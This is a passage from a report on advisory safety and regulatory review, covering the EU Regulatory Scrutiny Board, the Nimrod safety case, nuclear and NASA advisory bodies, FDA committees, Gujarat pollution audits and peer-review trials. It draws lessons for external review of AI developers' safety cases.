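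The difference of 32 percentage points probably overstates the effect of early advice. Departments that submitted early may have had more time or a better-prepared policy, and so would have done better anyway. The committee was also more likely to approve of a rationale it had helped to shape. Still, early advice should matter most for this part of an assessment, because a department that has consulted the public on only one option will find it hard to add others.

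The EU board also gives informal advice, and held 18 meetings to do so in 2023. Officials bring an outline of the problem and their planned methods before they write the draft. If the board finds that a planned survey will reach too few small companies, the officials can still change it.

### The cost of a negative opinion

The board's annual report also gives a rough idea of how much a failure delays a proposal. Of the 50 initiatives the board reviewed in 2023, 21 failed their first review. By 1 March 2024 the Commission had adopted 34 of the 50, including 11 that had failed at first and needed a second opinion. The other 10 failures must have been among the 16 initiatives still pending. 62% of the pending initiatives had therefore failed their first review, compared with 32% of the adopted ones.

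Some of this delay would have happened without the board, because a proposal with a confused purpose is likely to progress slowly. But even a modest delay gives a department a reason to fix faults that it would otherwise leave.

The board also reviews evaluations, which look back at laws already in force. Unlike an impact assessment, an evaluation does not have to be resubmitted after a negative opinion, and the department may publish it anyway. The board gave negative opinions on 29 of the 89 evaluations it reviewed from 2017 to 2023, or about a third, which is similar to the rate for impact assessments. Comparing how much the two kinds of document changed after a negative opinion would help to show whether the duty to resubmit leads to more revision than criticism alone.

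Critics also worry that the board may influence policy as well as evidence. In *The EU's Commission Regulatory Scrutiny Board*, a study commissioned by the Vienna Chamber of Labour and the campaign group LobbyControl, Pircher (2023) asks whether the board improves regulation or biases it. A preference for numbers could bias it, because the cost of filling in a form is much easier to estimate than the benefit of preventing an accident. Departments do quantify costs more often than benefits, so a reviewer who always asks for figures could make protective laws look worse than they are.

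### The AI Act and the tax omnibus

The EU's AI Act went through this process before it became law. According to the explanatory memorandum to the Commission's proposal, the board reviewed the impact assessment in December 2020 and gave a negative opinion. The Commission revised it substantially, and the board cleared it in March 2021. In an annex, the Commission listed the board's recommendations and explained how it had addressed them. Readers of the final assessment can therefore trace each criticism to a reply, which readers of an AI developer's risk report usually can't do.

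A more recent opinion gives a good idea of what the board asks for. In April 2026 the Commission submitted an assessment of a plan to simplify company taxation. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *Impact assessment / Omnibus on taxation* (2026) asks for six improvements:

| Requested improvement | Depth of revision |
|---|---|
| Better evidence of how much the current rules cost companies | New evidence |
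| A clearer link between each measure and the problem it should solve | Wording and new analysis |
| Effects on tax authorities and tax revenue | New analysis |
| Fuller analysis of costs, savings and the risk of tax avoidance | New analysis |
| Evidence for the assumptions, with tests of how much they matter | New evidence and analysis |
| Plain language for readers who are not experts | Wording |

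Five of the six requests need at least some new evidence or analysis, a larger share than among the issues that METR removed from its 2026 reviews of Anthropic. However, the Commission may have met some of the requests with only a sentence or two.

The fifth request shows why such details matter. The Commission had assumed that simpler treatment of research spending would cut companies' tax compliance costs by 0.5%. If those costs were a hypothetical €20 billion a year, a 0.5% cut would save companies €100 million. A 0.1% cut would save only €20 million, which would not cover the cost of a measure that governments spent €50 million to introduce.

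None of the six requests would change the policy directly, because the board has no say in it. But if the new analysis showed that the measure saves very little, ministers who read it might reconsider the policy.

### Going ahead after two negative opinions

The Commission has sometimes overruled the board. In 2022, after two negative opinions from the board, it proposed the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, which makes large companies check their suppliers for abuses. A year earlier, the board had passed the impact assessment for a related directive on sustainability reporting, with reservations. According to Bruegel, the board had warned about weak analysis of the effects on small companies and about reporting thresholds that differed between the two laws.

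In February 2025 the Commission proposed to loosen both laws in a package called Omnibus I. The changes to the reporting law would exempt smaller companies, align its threshold with that of the due diligence law and simplify the reporting standard. Bruegel points out that in its original opinion the board had identified all three problems that these changes address.

This is one of the few cases where later events test a reviewer's advice. The board's criticism had little effect in 2022, but three years later the Commission came to agree with much of it. This suggests that the objections were about more than presentation, and that the Commission could have dealt with them more cheaply before companies started to prepare for the rules. It doesn't prove that the board was right about the laws, since the political mood had also turned against regulation.

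### What happens when politicians are in a hurry

Many of the European Commission's legislative proposals have no impact assessment for the board to review. The Council of the European Union's *Handling of impact assessments within the Council* (2026) reports that an average of 48% of proposals since 2014 have come with one, but only 15% did in 2024. The board reviewed three assessments that year, which the report links to the elections and the change of Commission.

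In 2025 the European Commission presented 48 proposals from its annual work programmes under the EU's ordinary legislative procedure, and 23 of them had an impact assessment. For another 23, the Commission published a paper justifying the proposal within three months of presenting it. For the remaining two, it did neither. A paper published after the proposal can help the governments and members of parliament who vote on it, but it comes too late to inform the Commission's decision to propose the law.

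The rules require an impact assessment only where a proposal is likely to have significant effects and the Commission has a real choice between options. The lack of assessments was harder to excuse for the packages to simplify EU law. RegWatchEurope, a network of national scrutiny bodies, studied the first six packages, which changed more than 50 laws, and found no Commission impact assessment for any of them. Bruegel notes that the Commission cited urgency and political importance as reasons for skipping them.

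The European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration, received complaints about three urgent Commission proposals, on sustainability rules, farm policy and migrant smuggling. According to the Ombudsman's summary, the complainants did not accept that urgency justified the exemption. In the sustainability case, they also objected that the Commission had cut short the consultation between its own departments. In November 2025, the Ombudsman announced in *Ombudsman finds maladministration in how Commission prepared urgent legislative proposals* that the procedural shortcomings, taken together, amounted to maladministration. The Ombudsman can criticise the Commission but can't cancel a proposal, so here too the review was advisory.

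On 28 April 2026 the Commission's president decided that the board should review omnibus packages without rating them. The board met the next day to discuss the tax omnibus. It asked for "substantial improvements" and told the department to revise the report before consulting the rest of the Commission, but gave no positive or negative opinion. It followed the same rule in May in *Impact assessment / Omnibus to simplify energy product legislation* (Regulatory Scrutiny Board, 2026).

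This is better than no review, because the Commission still receives and publishes the criticism. But without a negative opinion, nothing triggers a compulsory second review, and nobody outside the department checks the revision before the proposal moves on. The vice-president also no longer has to take responsibility for overruling the board. The board might have passed the tax assessment with reservations under the old rules, so the change may not have mattered in that case. If the Commission releases the drafts, researchers could compare how much departments revise rated and unrated assessments.

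Britain has had similar trouble. In April 2025, Parliament passed an emergency law on the steel industry in a single day. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Bill* (2025) records that the department submitted its impact assessment late. The committee sent its opinion in December, and the department published the assessment in January 2026, nine months after the vote. The review came too late to inform the vote, but it could still help later evaluations of the law.

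Urgency is sometimes a good reason to act before a review. A steelworks that is about to close, for example, can't wait for two rounds of review. But the people who want to skip the review usually also decide whether the matter is urgent. A rule could instead require them to ask someone else for an exemption and submit the assessment by a fixed date afterwards.

### What carries over to AI developers

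The figures suggest that a first draft from a competent team is often inadequate, even when the team knows the standard and has written many such documents. METR found no critical issue in its first three reviews, but this is weak evidence that Anthropic's drafts are better than the Commission's. If Anthropic's drafts failed as often as the Commission's, 38% of the time, there would still be a 24% chance that three in a row passed. The standards also differ, because the board judges the document, while METR's grades depend on the conclusion.

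The high pass rates after revision are a weaker guide to what AI developers would do. Officials in Brussels revise a failed assessment because their proposal normally can't proceed until they do, whereas an AI developer can launch despite a harsh review. The closest government equivalent may be the unrated opinions of 2026, in which the board lists faults but can't require a second submission.

A developer also has more control over its reviewer than a Commission department has over the board. The department can't choose a friendlier board, limit the review to what it can fix in 14 working days, or keep the opinion secret once the Commission has adopted the proposal. If the process fails, outsiders can complain to the Ombudsman. Most AI developers haven't made such specific commitments, so a complainant often has no rule to cite.

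Many laws have costs that can be measured within a few years, so departments and reviewers can find out who was right. Reviewers of claims about catastrophe can rarely find this out, so they may repeat mistakes for longer without noticing.

An impact assessment has to compare several options, and the boards often find that the author has treated the alternatives unfairly. A safety case usually defends a single decision, but it would be easy to require a comparison there too. If Alder's developer had to compare a full launch with a launch to 100 vetted customers and a six-week delay to repair the filter, a reviewer could ask why it had rejected the safer options. The developer might still choose the full launch, but it would have to explain what it would gain by taking the extra risk.

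The Commission's handling of urgent proposals is less encouraging. It has written rules, a standing board and no commercial rivals, but it still skipped assessments for some of its most important proposals. A developer that expects a competitor to launch next week has a stronger reason to skip the review. Unless a contract or policy prevents it, the same managers who set the launch date can decide that there is no time for a review.

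## Historical record: advisory safety review in defence, nuclear power, spaceflight and medicine

A weak safety review in military aviation, nuclear power, spaceflight or medicine can lead to deaths, whereas a weak impact assessment usually wastes money. After an accident in these fields, investigators often publish what the advisers did. None of the advisers could block the decision, but some had much more influence than others.

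### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 an RAF reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in the air. The crew could not reach the part of the fuselage where the fire was (Haddon-Cave, 2017). The aircraft exploded about six minutes after the first warning, and all 14 people on board died.

*The Nimrod Review* (2009) describes a two-year inquiry, led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, into the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230. Its executive summary concludes that fuel probably overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a hot air duct. Engineers had introduced the relevant design flaws in about 1969, 1979 and 1989.

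Regulations had required a safety case for military aircraft since September 2002. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence (MOD) wrote the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. Defense Industry Daily's *Coroner Delivers Scathing Indictment of UK Nimrod Fleet, Procedures* puts the cost of the safety case work at £400,000.

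According to Haddon-Cave, it went wrong in four steps:

1. BAE Systems listed the aircraft's hazards but left 40% of them "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The fire hazard from the duct, number H73, was both.
2. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the task, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open.
3. QinetiQ sent someone poorly briefed to the critical meeting, asked no intelligent questions, and later signed off the work without having read any of BAE Systems' reports.
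4. The project team, which had not read the reports carefully either, also signed off the work. It then assessed the remaining hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable".

Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss of the aircraft. Finding the unfinished work would not have taken much expertise. If QinetiQ had checked the status of five hazards chosen at random, it would have had about a 92% chance of finding at least one still open.

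### What the independent adviser was for

The project team never properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the safety case, and QinetiQ never clarified its own role. Haddon-Cave, quoted in The Independent, said QinetiQ should have been the ministry's independent "conscience". Instead, the project team could treat QinetiQ's signature as proof of a check QinetiQ had not done.

This is the false assurance that critics of safety cases worry about. QinetiQ could have refused to sign but didn't, and a veto would not have helped because it had no objection to enforce.

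The terms of the review could have made such a failure less likely by requiring QinetiQ to send the ministry a list of the documents it had read and its objections to each. An empty list would have been easy to notice. METR's published reviews of Anthropic's reports come close to this, since they show which claims METR examined and what it thought of them.

Haddon-Cave called QinetiQ's approach "fundamentally lax and compliant". That could describe a company reluctant to upset its customers or one that simply didn't do the work. He did recommend changing the relationships between the ministry, BAE Systems and QinetiQ.

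### Money, time and thirty years of safe flying

The pressure on the ministry is better documented. After a 1998 defence review, the organisation that supported the ministry's equipment had to cut its costs by 20% in five years. *XV230 Chapter 13*, from the full report, describes how safety and airworthiness "slipped off the top of the agenda" just as the ageing Nimrods needed more care. A 1998 Nimrod report had warned of the conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands, but the ministry did not take enough notice.

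The pressure also affected how the safety case was prepared. The project team put a relatively junior person in charge without enough supervision, and BAE Systems rushed its part and cut corners. The RAF would probably have scrapped XV230 already if the replacement aircraft had not been delayed. A former senior officer told the inquiry that officers who wanted promotion used to have to be on top of airworthiness, but by 2004 they had to be on top of the budget.

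Almost everyone involved also assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* highlights the review's description of the safety case as an "archaeological" exercise, in which people dug up old design documents instead of doing new analysis.

A long record of safe flying is evidence of safety, but it can be weaker than it feels. If a fleet has made 60,000 flights without a fatal fire, that rules out a risk above about one in 20,000 per flight, at the usual 95% confidence level. At 2,000 flights a year, the fleet could still lose an aircraft every ten years on average. The Nimrod's early record was even weaker evidence about refuelling, because the permanent refuelling system dated only from about 1989 and the RAF had since begun to use the aircraft more heavily.

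The Nimrod's reviewers relied on the aircraft's record of use instead of the written argument. METR also gave weight to a record of use in its review of Opus 4.6, but it still criticised the written argument.

### What Haddon-Cave recommended

Haddon-Cave counts 84 recommendations in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013). The ministry accepted 80 of them and agreed to create an independent military airworthiness authority, according to the *Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009).

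Haddon-Cave wanted the Ministry of Defence to write safety cases itself, keep them short and rename them "Risk Cases", which might help against confirmation bias. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* lists the faults the review found, including audits that checked the process and not the product. An auditor who checked only the process could have confirmed that the Nimrod had a hazard list without examining what was on it.

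As well as a better adviser, Haddon-Cave wanted independence in setting policy, regulating, auditing and enforcing, and a "questioning culture" in which people ask "Can you show me?" and "Can you prove it?"

BAE Systems replied that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. The claim has some merit, because most of the wreckage disappeared before anyone could examine it. But British and American air accident investigators confirmed the main conclusions of the RAF's own inquiry. The faults in the safety case also don't depend on exactly where the fuel came from, since the hazards were already recorded as unresolved before the aircraft took off.

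Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), now teaches its inspectors about the shortcomings and traps of the Nimrod safety case in an appendix to its guidance on safety cases.

### Explaining a refusal to the regulator

Britain's nuclear site licences deal with advice in a more demanding way. Each operator must set up a nuclear safety committee and refer certain safety matters to it. The committee only advises, but the licence makes its advice hard to ignore quietly. Licence Condition 13, which ONR quotes in a guide, contains these duties:

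| Clause | What the operator must do |
|---|---|
| 13(7) | Make sure that the committee considers matters and advises only in a properly constituted meeting |
| 13(8) | Send ONR a full and accurate record of each meeting, including any advice, within 14 days |
| 13(9) | Give ONR any documents the committee considered, if ONR specifies them |
| 13(10) | Notify ONR as soon as practicable if it intends to reject any advice, in whole or in part, and give its reasons |
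| 13(11) | Follow arrangements made in advance if it needs advice on an urgent proposal |

13(10) is strict in two ways. The duty starts when the operator *intends* to reject advice, so ONR may hear of the dispute before the operator acts. It also covers partial rejection, so an operator can't adopt part of a recommendation and stay silent about the rest. However, the clause does not require the operator to wait for ONR's answer, and it is less clear about what happens if an operator accepts advice and then takes three years to carry it out.

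Clause 13(7) prevents a manager from informally asking the most sympathetic member of the committee for an opinion and later claiming to have consulted the committee. The clause on urgent proposals covers the situation in which the European Commission skipped its own assessments, but it requires the operator to settle the emergency procedure beforehand and the committee to consider that procedure.

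The regulator also checks the committee's terms of reference. When the company building the Sizewell C power station submitted its committee's terms for approval, ONR (2025) examined the wording, the membership and how the committee had worked before.

The operator gives its reasons to ONR, so the public is mostly left out. This may be enough for a decision about a nuclear plant, because ONR understands the subject and has formal powers over the operator. ONR could publish the number of rejections it hears of each year, which would help outsiders judge how well the condition works. A very low number could mean that operators take advice seriously, or that committees avoid giving advice they expect the operator to reject.

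If Alder's developer had to follow clause 13(10), it could still launch with the faulty filter, but it would first have to tell a regulator that it meant to reject the reviewer's advice and explain why a six-week repair was not worthwhile. No AI developer's policy described so far includes such a duty.

### Letters that anyone can read

In the United States, advice on reactor safety became public because of a dispute about one plant. In 1956 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts, reviewed plans for the Enrico Fermi fast reactor near Detroit and found too little information to be sure that the plant could run there without endangering the public. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, approved construction anyway and did not publish the committee's letter.

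After members of Congress objected, the law was changed in 1957. The committee now had to review every application for a power reactor licence, and its reports became public, except for classified material. The commission could still overrule the committee, but it could no longer do so secretly.

One of the committee's later letters on the same plant, *Report on Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant* (1962), shows how detailed such advice could be. The committee concluded that the reactor could run safely at up to 1 megawatt of heat, while the operator was preparing for 200 megawatts. It listed equipment that was desirable or necessary at high power but not at 1 megawatt, including a protective dome, instruments to detect damaged fuel, and automatic controls. It also recorded that one member, Henry Newson, had taken no part in the review.

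Limited approval, unlike a plain yes or no, let the operator start, collect evidence at low power and come back with a better case for high power. A reviewer of an AI developer's safety case could do the same by finding it adequate for 100 vetted customers but not for a public launch.

Despite the committee's work, the plant had an accident in 1966. A piece of metal came loose, blocked the flow of coolant and caused some of the fuel to melt, though nobody was hurt. The metal came from a safety feature the designers had added late in the project. Reviewers who ask for extra safeguards should therefore consider what new faults those safeguards could introduce.

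Public advice can also reveal that advisers are more lenient than the regulator's own staff. *ACRS 1964 Letter Reports*, an index kept by the present US regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, includes a letter of 20 October 1964 on a plant planned for Bodega Bay, California, near the San Andreas fault. The advisory committee thought the plant could be built safely. Staff at the regulator of the time disagreed because of the earthquake risk, and the company abandoned the project within days. If the committee had been the only reviewer, the plant might have been built.

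### NASA's panel before and after Columbia

Haddon-Cave found 12 parallels between the causes of the Nimrod and space shuttle Columbia accidents, including budget cuts, outsourcing and optimism based on past success. When Columbia was lost, NASA had a standing group of outside safety advisers, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress had created after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967. The panel could study NASA's plans and advise the agency's head, but could not stop a launch.

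In April 2002 Richard Blomberg, who had just stepped down as the panel's chair, told Congress that he had never been as concerned about the shuttle's safety as he was then. He feared that NASA was putting off upgrades and repairs, and that nobody would know when the margin of safety had become too small, though he was not predicting an accident on the next flight.

On 1 February 2003 Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing its seven astronauts. A piece of foam had fallen from the fuel tank during launch and damaged the wing. Blomberg had not warned of that danger, although his warning looks prophetic in hindsight. NASA could have paid for every upgrade he wanted and still lost Columbia. His advice was about how NASA ran the programme, which is hard to turn into a single repair before the next launch.

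Accident investigators and members of Congress then criticised the panel as ineffective. All nine members resigned in September 2003, seven months after the accident. A mass resignation can be advisers' strongest protest, but it is most effective before a decision is made. This one mainly allowed NASA to appoint new members.

NASA rebuilt the panel, and a 2005 law required it to report every year to Congress as well as to NASA. Its public meetings have since made some problems harder to play down. At one meeting in February 2020, a panel member disclosed that Boeing's Starliner capsule had a serious software fault on its first test flight besides the one already known. Engineers had found and corrected this fault during the flight. NASA and Boeing held a press briefing about it the next day.

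The panel changed what the public and Congress knew, but it deserves no credit for the repair because it did not discover the fault. Informing the public and Congress is a different kind of success from improving a safety case, and it may affect the next decision more than the last one.

### When failures are the only cases people study

These cases are a poor sample of advisory review because investigators study disasters in far more detail than successes. If advisers signed documents unread on 20 projects out of 1,000 and one of those 20 ended in disaster, an inquiry would describe that one in detail. Readers would still not know what happened on the other 19, or on the 980 projects with more careful advisers.

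*Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* makes a similar complaint about Leveson's criticism of safety cases, arguing that it gave far more space to the Nimrod than to researchers who viewed safety cases more favourably. It also argues that published data, for example from the North Sea, did not support one of her claims about offshore oil and gas. But both sides lack good data. Sujan (2016) cites studies that found little evidence of how effective safety cases are as a tool for regulators.

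The Nimrod case shows that a safety case can pass review by an independent adviser with its main hazard unresolved, but one example does not show how often this happens. To estimate that, researchers need a field that records all advice, including advice that had no notable consequences.

### How often the FDA follows its advisers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps such a record. It asks committees of outside experts for advice on some new drugs, usually those that raise difficult questions. The experts read the evidence, hear from the company and FDA staff, and vote in public. The FDA then decides whether to approve the drug, and may disagree with the committee.

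Daval and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making on Prescription Drugs*, compared votes from 2010 to 2021 with what the FDA did afterwards. Its actions matched 88% of the votes overall. For new drugs, the results depended heavily on which way the committee had voted:

| Committee's vote on a new drug | FDA approved | FDA did not approve |
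|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 97% | 3% |
| Unfavourable | 33% | 67% |

A drug company with a favourable vote could therefore be almost sure of approval, while one with an unfavourable vote still had a one-in-three chance. The second figure matters more to a reviewer worried about safety. Objections seem to influence the decision strongly, but much less than a veto would.

In contrast, Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) found in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* that the FDA disagreed with 22% of recommendations from 2008 to 2015, and was the stricter side in three-quarters of these disagreements. The two studies cover different years and kinds of question, and the date of the count may matter too. If the FDA refuses a drug that the committee supported, then approves it two years later with more data, an early count records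 a disagreement in which the FDA was stricter, while a late count records agreement.

Neither study measures how many decisions the committees changed. If, for example, the FDA's staff would have turned down 60% of the drugs that got an unfavourable vote even without a committee, the advice would account for only 7 of the 67 percentage points in the table. The experts also read the staff's analysis before they vote, so the FDA influences its advisers too.

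The best-known case of the FDA approving a drug against its advisory committee's advice is aducanumab, for Alzheimer's disease. In November 2020 the committee voted on whether the company's one successful trial was good enough as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and none voted yes. The FDA approved the drug in June 2021 on different grounds, its effect on a protein in the brain, and three committee members resigned. Because the vote was public, doctors and insurers knew of the experts' doubts. Many were reluctant to use or pay for the drug, and its maker discontinued it in 2024.

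The advice did not change the decision, but it affected what followed. An AI developer's customers could react the same way to a critical review if they can read it before they buy.

The FDA's advisory committees advise a regulator that can block a drug's sale and does not profit from it, whereas METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports go mainly to the company that wants to release the model. The FDA's figures are therefore a better guide to what might happen if reviewers of safety cases advised a regulator than to the current arrangement.

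### Faults in the arguments themselves

The FDA's record concerns decisions and provides little evidence on whether review improves a written argument. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), Greenwell, Knight and colleagues surveyed real safety arguments and the general literature on bad reasoning, and sorted the fallacies into groups such as circular reasoning, unsupported assertions and the omission of key evidence. They wanted to help engineers with no training in logic find such errors in their own work and in other people's.

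Such a list might well include the assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" and the claim that Alder is harmless because nobody has yet seen it do harm. A reviewer who uses the list may notice more of these steps. It won't help her find a hazard that the safety case omits, such as a hot duct next to a fuel tank, because a case can leave out a hazard without making an invalid inference.

The number of fallacies found also depends on the reviewer. Suppose two reviewers each mark 10 of the 100 steps in Alder's safety case. If they marked steps at random, they would agree on about one. If they agree on only two, the developer can't tell whether each reviewer missed most of the faults or they disagree about what a fault is. If they agree on eight, the developer has a much better reason to start rewriting. Hiring a second reviewer costs little compared with delaying a launch, and discussion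 would resolve some of the reviewers' disagreements.

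## Controlled experiments on review and auditing

When a developer revises its safety case after a review, outsiders can rarely tell whether it would have made the same changes without it. Researchers can answer this kind of question by randomly assigning reviewers or the terms they work under. They have done so with pollution audits and scientific journals, where there are many documents and a second team can check some of the reviewers' findings.

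### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting factories to commission a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits the plant three times a year, measures the pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the state regulator. The plant normally chooses and pays the auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

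The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. For a randomly chosen half of them, the researchers changed the auditors' terms in four ways:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
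- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some of the plants still under the old terms. Auditors didn't know this might happen. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups.

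| Measure | Old terms | New terms |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that fell just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings for airborne particles that fell just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old terms, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles, while the back-checks showed that 59% did. The new terms cut false reports of compliance by about four-fifths.

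Several firms worked under both sets of terms at once, and they reported higher pollution at the plants under the new terms. A tendency for more honest firms to volunteer for the new terms would not explain this result. It supports the prediction that reviewers raise fewer serious objections when the client chooses and pays them.

### Which plants cleaned up

More accurate reports also led some plants to pollute less. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because of cleaner waste water. The size of this effect is uncertain because a few extremely dirty plants under the old terms account for part of it. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the estimated reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

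The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. How the regulator enforced the limit probably explains this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, but in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded it more than tenfold.

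The rule C < V + p × L would predict this. Honest auditing raised the chance of exposure, p, for every plant, but the loss from exposure, L, was large only for the worst polluters.

### Four changes at once

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They had too few plants to test the changes separately, and thought some would not work on their own. A plant could still bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody checked the readings, and an auditor facing occasional checks could still profit from a reputation for leniency if plants still chose their auditors.

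The accuracy bonus began a year after the other changes, which provides some separate evidence of its effect. Reported pollution at the plants under the new terms had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus started. But the bonus started at the same time for every auditor under the new terms, so no random comparison isolates its effect, and something else that changed for those plants at the start of the second year could have contributed.

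This limits what AI developers can learn from the trial. If a fund paid reviewers but developers still chose them, only one part of the package would be in place, and nobody knows whether that part works alone. The same is true of the Long-Term Benefit Trust's power to approve the reviewers that Anthropic selects.

Back-checks are also harder to apply to safety cases. A second engineer can measure the same chimney a week later, but a claim such as "the risk is very low" can't be checked with an instrument. A second team could still rerun a fifth of the tests that a reviewer relied on, or repeat some of the reviewer's interviews.

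Another difference is that Gujarat's auditors were inventing numbers for clients who paid them, while METR takes no payment from the developers it reviews, so assigning METR's reviewers at random would probably change its findings much less. The Gujarat results are most relevant to the paid evaluators that developers have begun to hire.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, mainly from cleaner water and air. They warn that these figures depend on strong assumptions.

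### Papers before and after peer review

Peer review at scientific journals is closer to advisory review than the Gujarat audits are, because journal reviewers also criticise an argument rather than measure a factory. They read a draft, list its faults and advise an editor, who decides whether to publish. Authors have a strong reason to respond because the editor can reject the paper, so journals probably get more revision than a reviewer whom the developer is free to ignore.

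Fletcher and Fletcher (2011), in *The effectiveness of journal peer review*, write that journals have justified their review practices mainly by tradition and argument. Both had earlier worked with Steven Goodman on one of the first attempts to measure the effect of peer review. Goodman and colleagues (1994) asked experts to score 111 papers accepted by the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, using versions from before and after review and editing. The experts did not know which version they were reading.

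The average score on a five-point scale rose by 0.23 from about 3.5, and 33 of the 34 items improved. The largest gains were in how authors discussed the limits of their studies, how far they generalised and how strongly they stated their conclusions. Papers in the weaker half improved two to three times as much as those in the stronger half.

Review therefore made authors more careful about what they claimed, and METR often asks the same of Anthropic. But Goodman had no comparison group of papers that skipped review. Some authors would have improved their drafts anyway after a few months, and the journal's editors made some of the changes. HealthDay (2025) describes a newer before-and-after study of 496 clinical trial reports submitted to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which also found improvements in the abstracts and has the same weakness.

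### Adding a statistician or a checklist

Journals can experiment with the kind of review a paper gets, though they won't publish papers unreviewed for an experiment. *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* (Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues, 2007) reports an experiment of this kind at *Medicina Clínica*, a Spanish medical journal. Every paper went to two clinical reviewers. The researchers chose at random which papers also went to a statistician, and which reviewers received a checklist of what a good paper should report.

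Two assessors used an expanded version of Goodman's scale, which ran from 36 to 180 points, to score 115 papers before and after review. They knew which draft came later, but not what kind of review the paper had received.

| Change to the review | Extra improvement | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a statistician | 5.5 points | 4.3 to 6.7 |
| Suggesting a checklist | 0.9 points | −0.3 to 2.1 |

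Adding a statistician to the clinicians reviewing a paper roughly doubled the average improvement, from about 4.6 points to about 10. Papers started low, at an average of 84.5 points, or about 2.3 out of 5 per item, and a ten-point gain raised that to only about 2.6. The largest effects were on the description of statistical methods, the clarity of the results and the account of the study's design.

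The experiment can't separate the value of statistical expertise from that of a third reader, because a third clinician might also have helped, though perhaps less with the statistics. Cobo and colleagues could have tested this by sending another group of papers to three clinicians.

An earlier trial at the same journal, with 43 papers, found improvement on several secondary measures but not on the main one. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a review of such experiments, combined the two trials and estimated a gain of 0.58 standard deviations from adding a statistician. The confidence interval runs from 0.19 to 0.98, so the true effect could be small or large. Both trials also came from one research team at one journal.

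The weak result for checklists may reflect how the journal used them. It sent reviewers a checklist with a letter, and nobody asked whether they had opened it. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, concludes that emails reminding reviewers about checklists probably make little or no difference to how completely papers report their methods.

Results look somewhat better when someone is assigned to use the checklist. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* cites a later trial in which an additional review based on reporting guidelines seemed to improve papers slightly, though not conclusively. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, trained junior researchers using a structured online tool spotted poor reporting more accurately than the journals' usual reviewers did.

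A safety case reviewer could apply this by asking one colleague to check only whether each claim states its test, date and sample size. Such a checklist would have caught some faults in Anthropic's staff survey, such as the missing answer. It would be less likely to reveal that replacing a researcher is the wrong threshold.

### How many serious faults reviewers catch

Better scores don't reveal how many faults remain. To measure that, researchers have to know what the faults are, so some have planted them.

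In *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues inserted nine major and five minor errors into each of three published reports of medical trials. They sent the papers one at a time to about 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. After the first paper, a third of the reviewers attended a one-day workshop, a third received a self-teaching package and the rest got no training.

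*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), a later analysis of the same trial, reports that reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30% overall.

Training helped reviewers a little. On the second paper, reviewers with the self-teaching package found 3.14 major errors on average and those from the workshop found 2.96, compared with 2.13 in the untrained group. Six months after training, the differences were no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for each group's initial performance.

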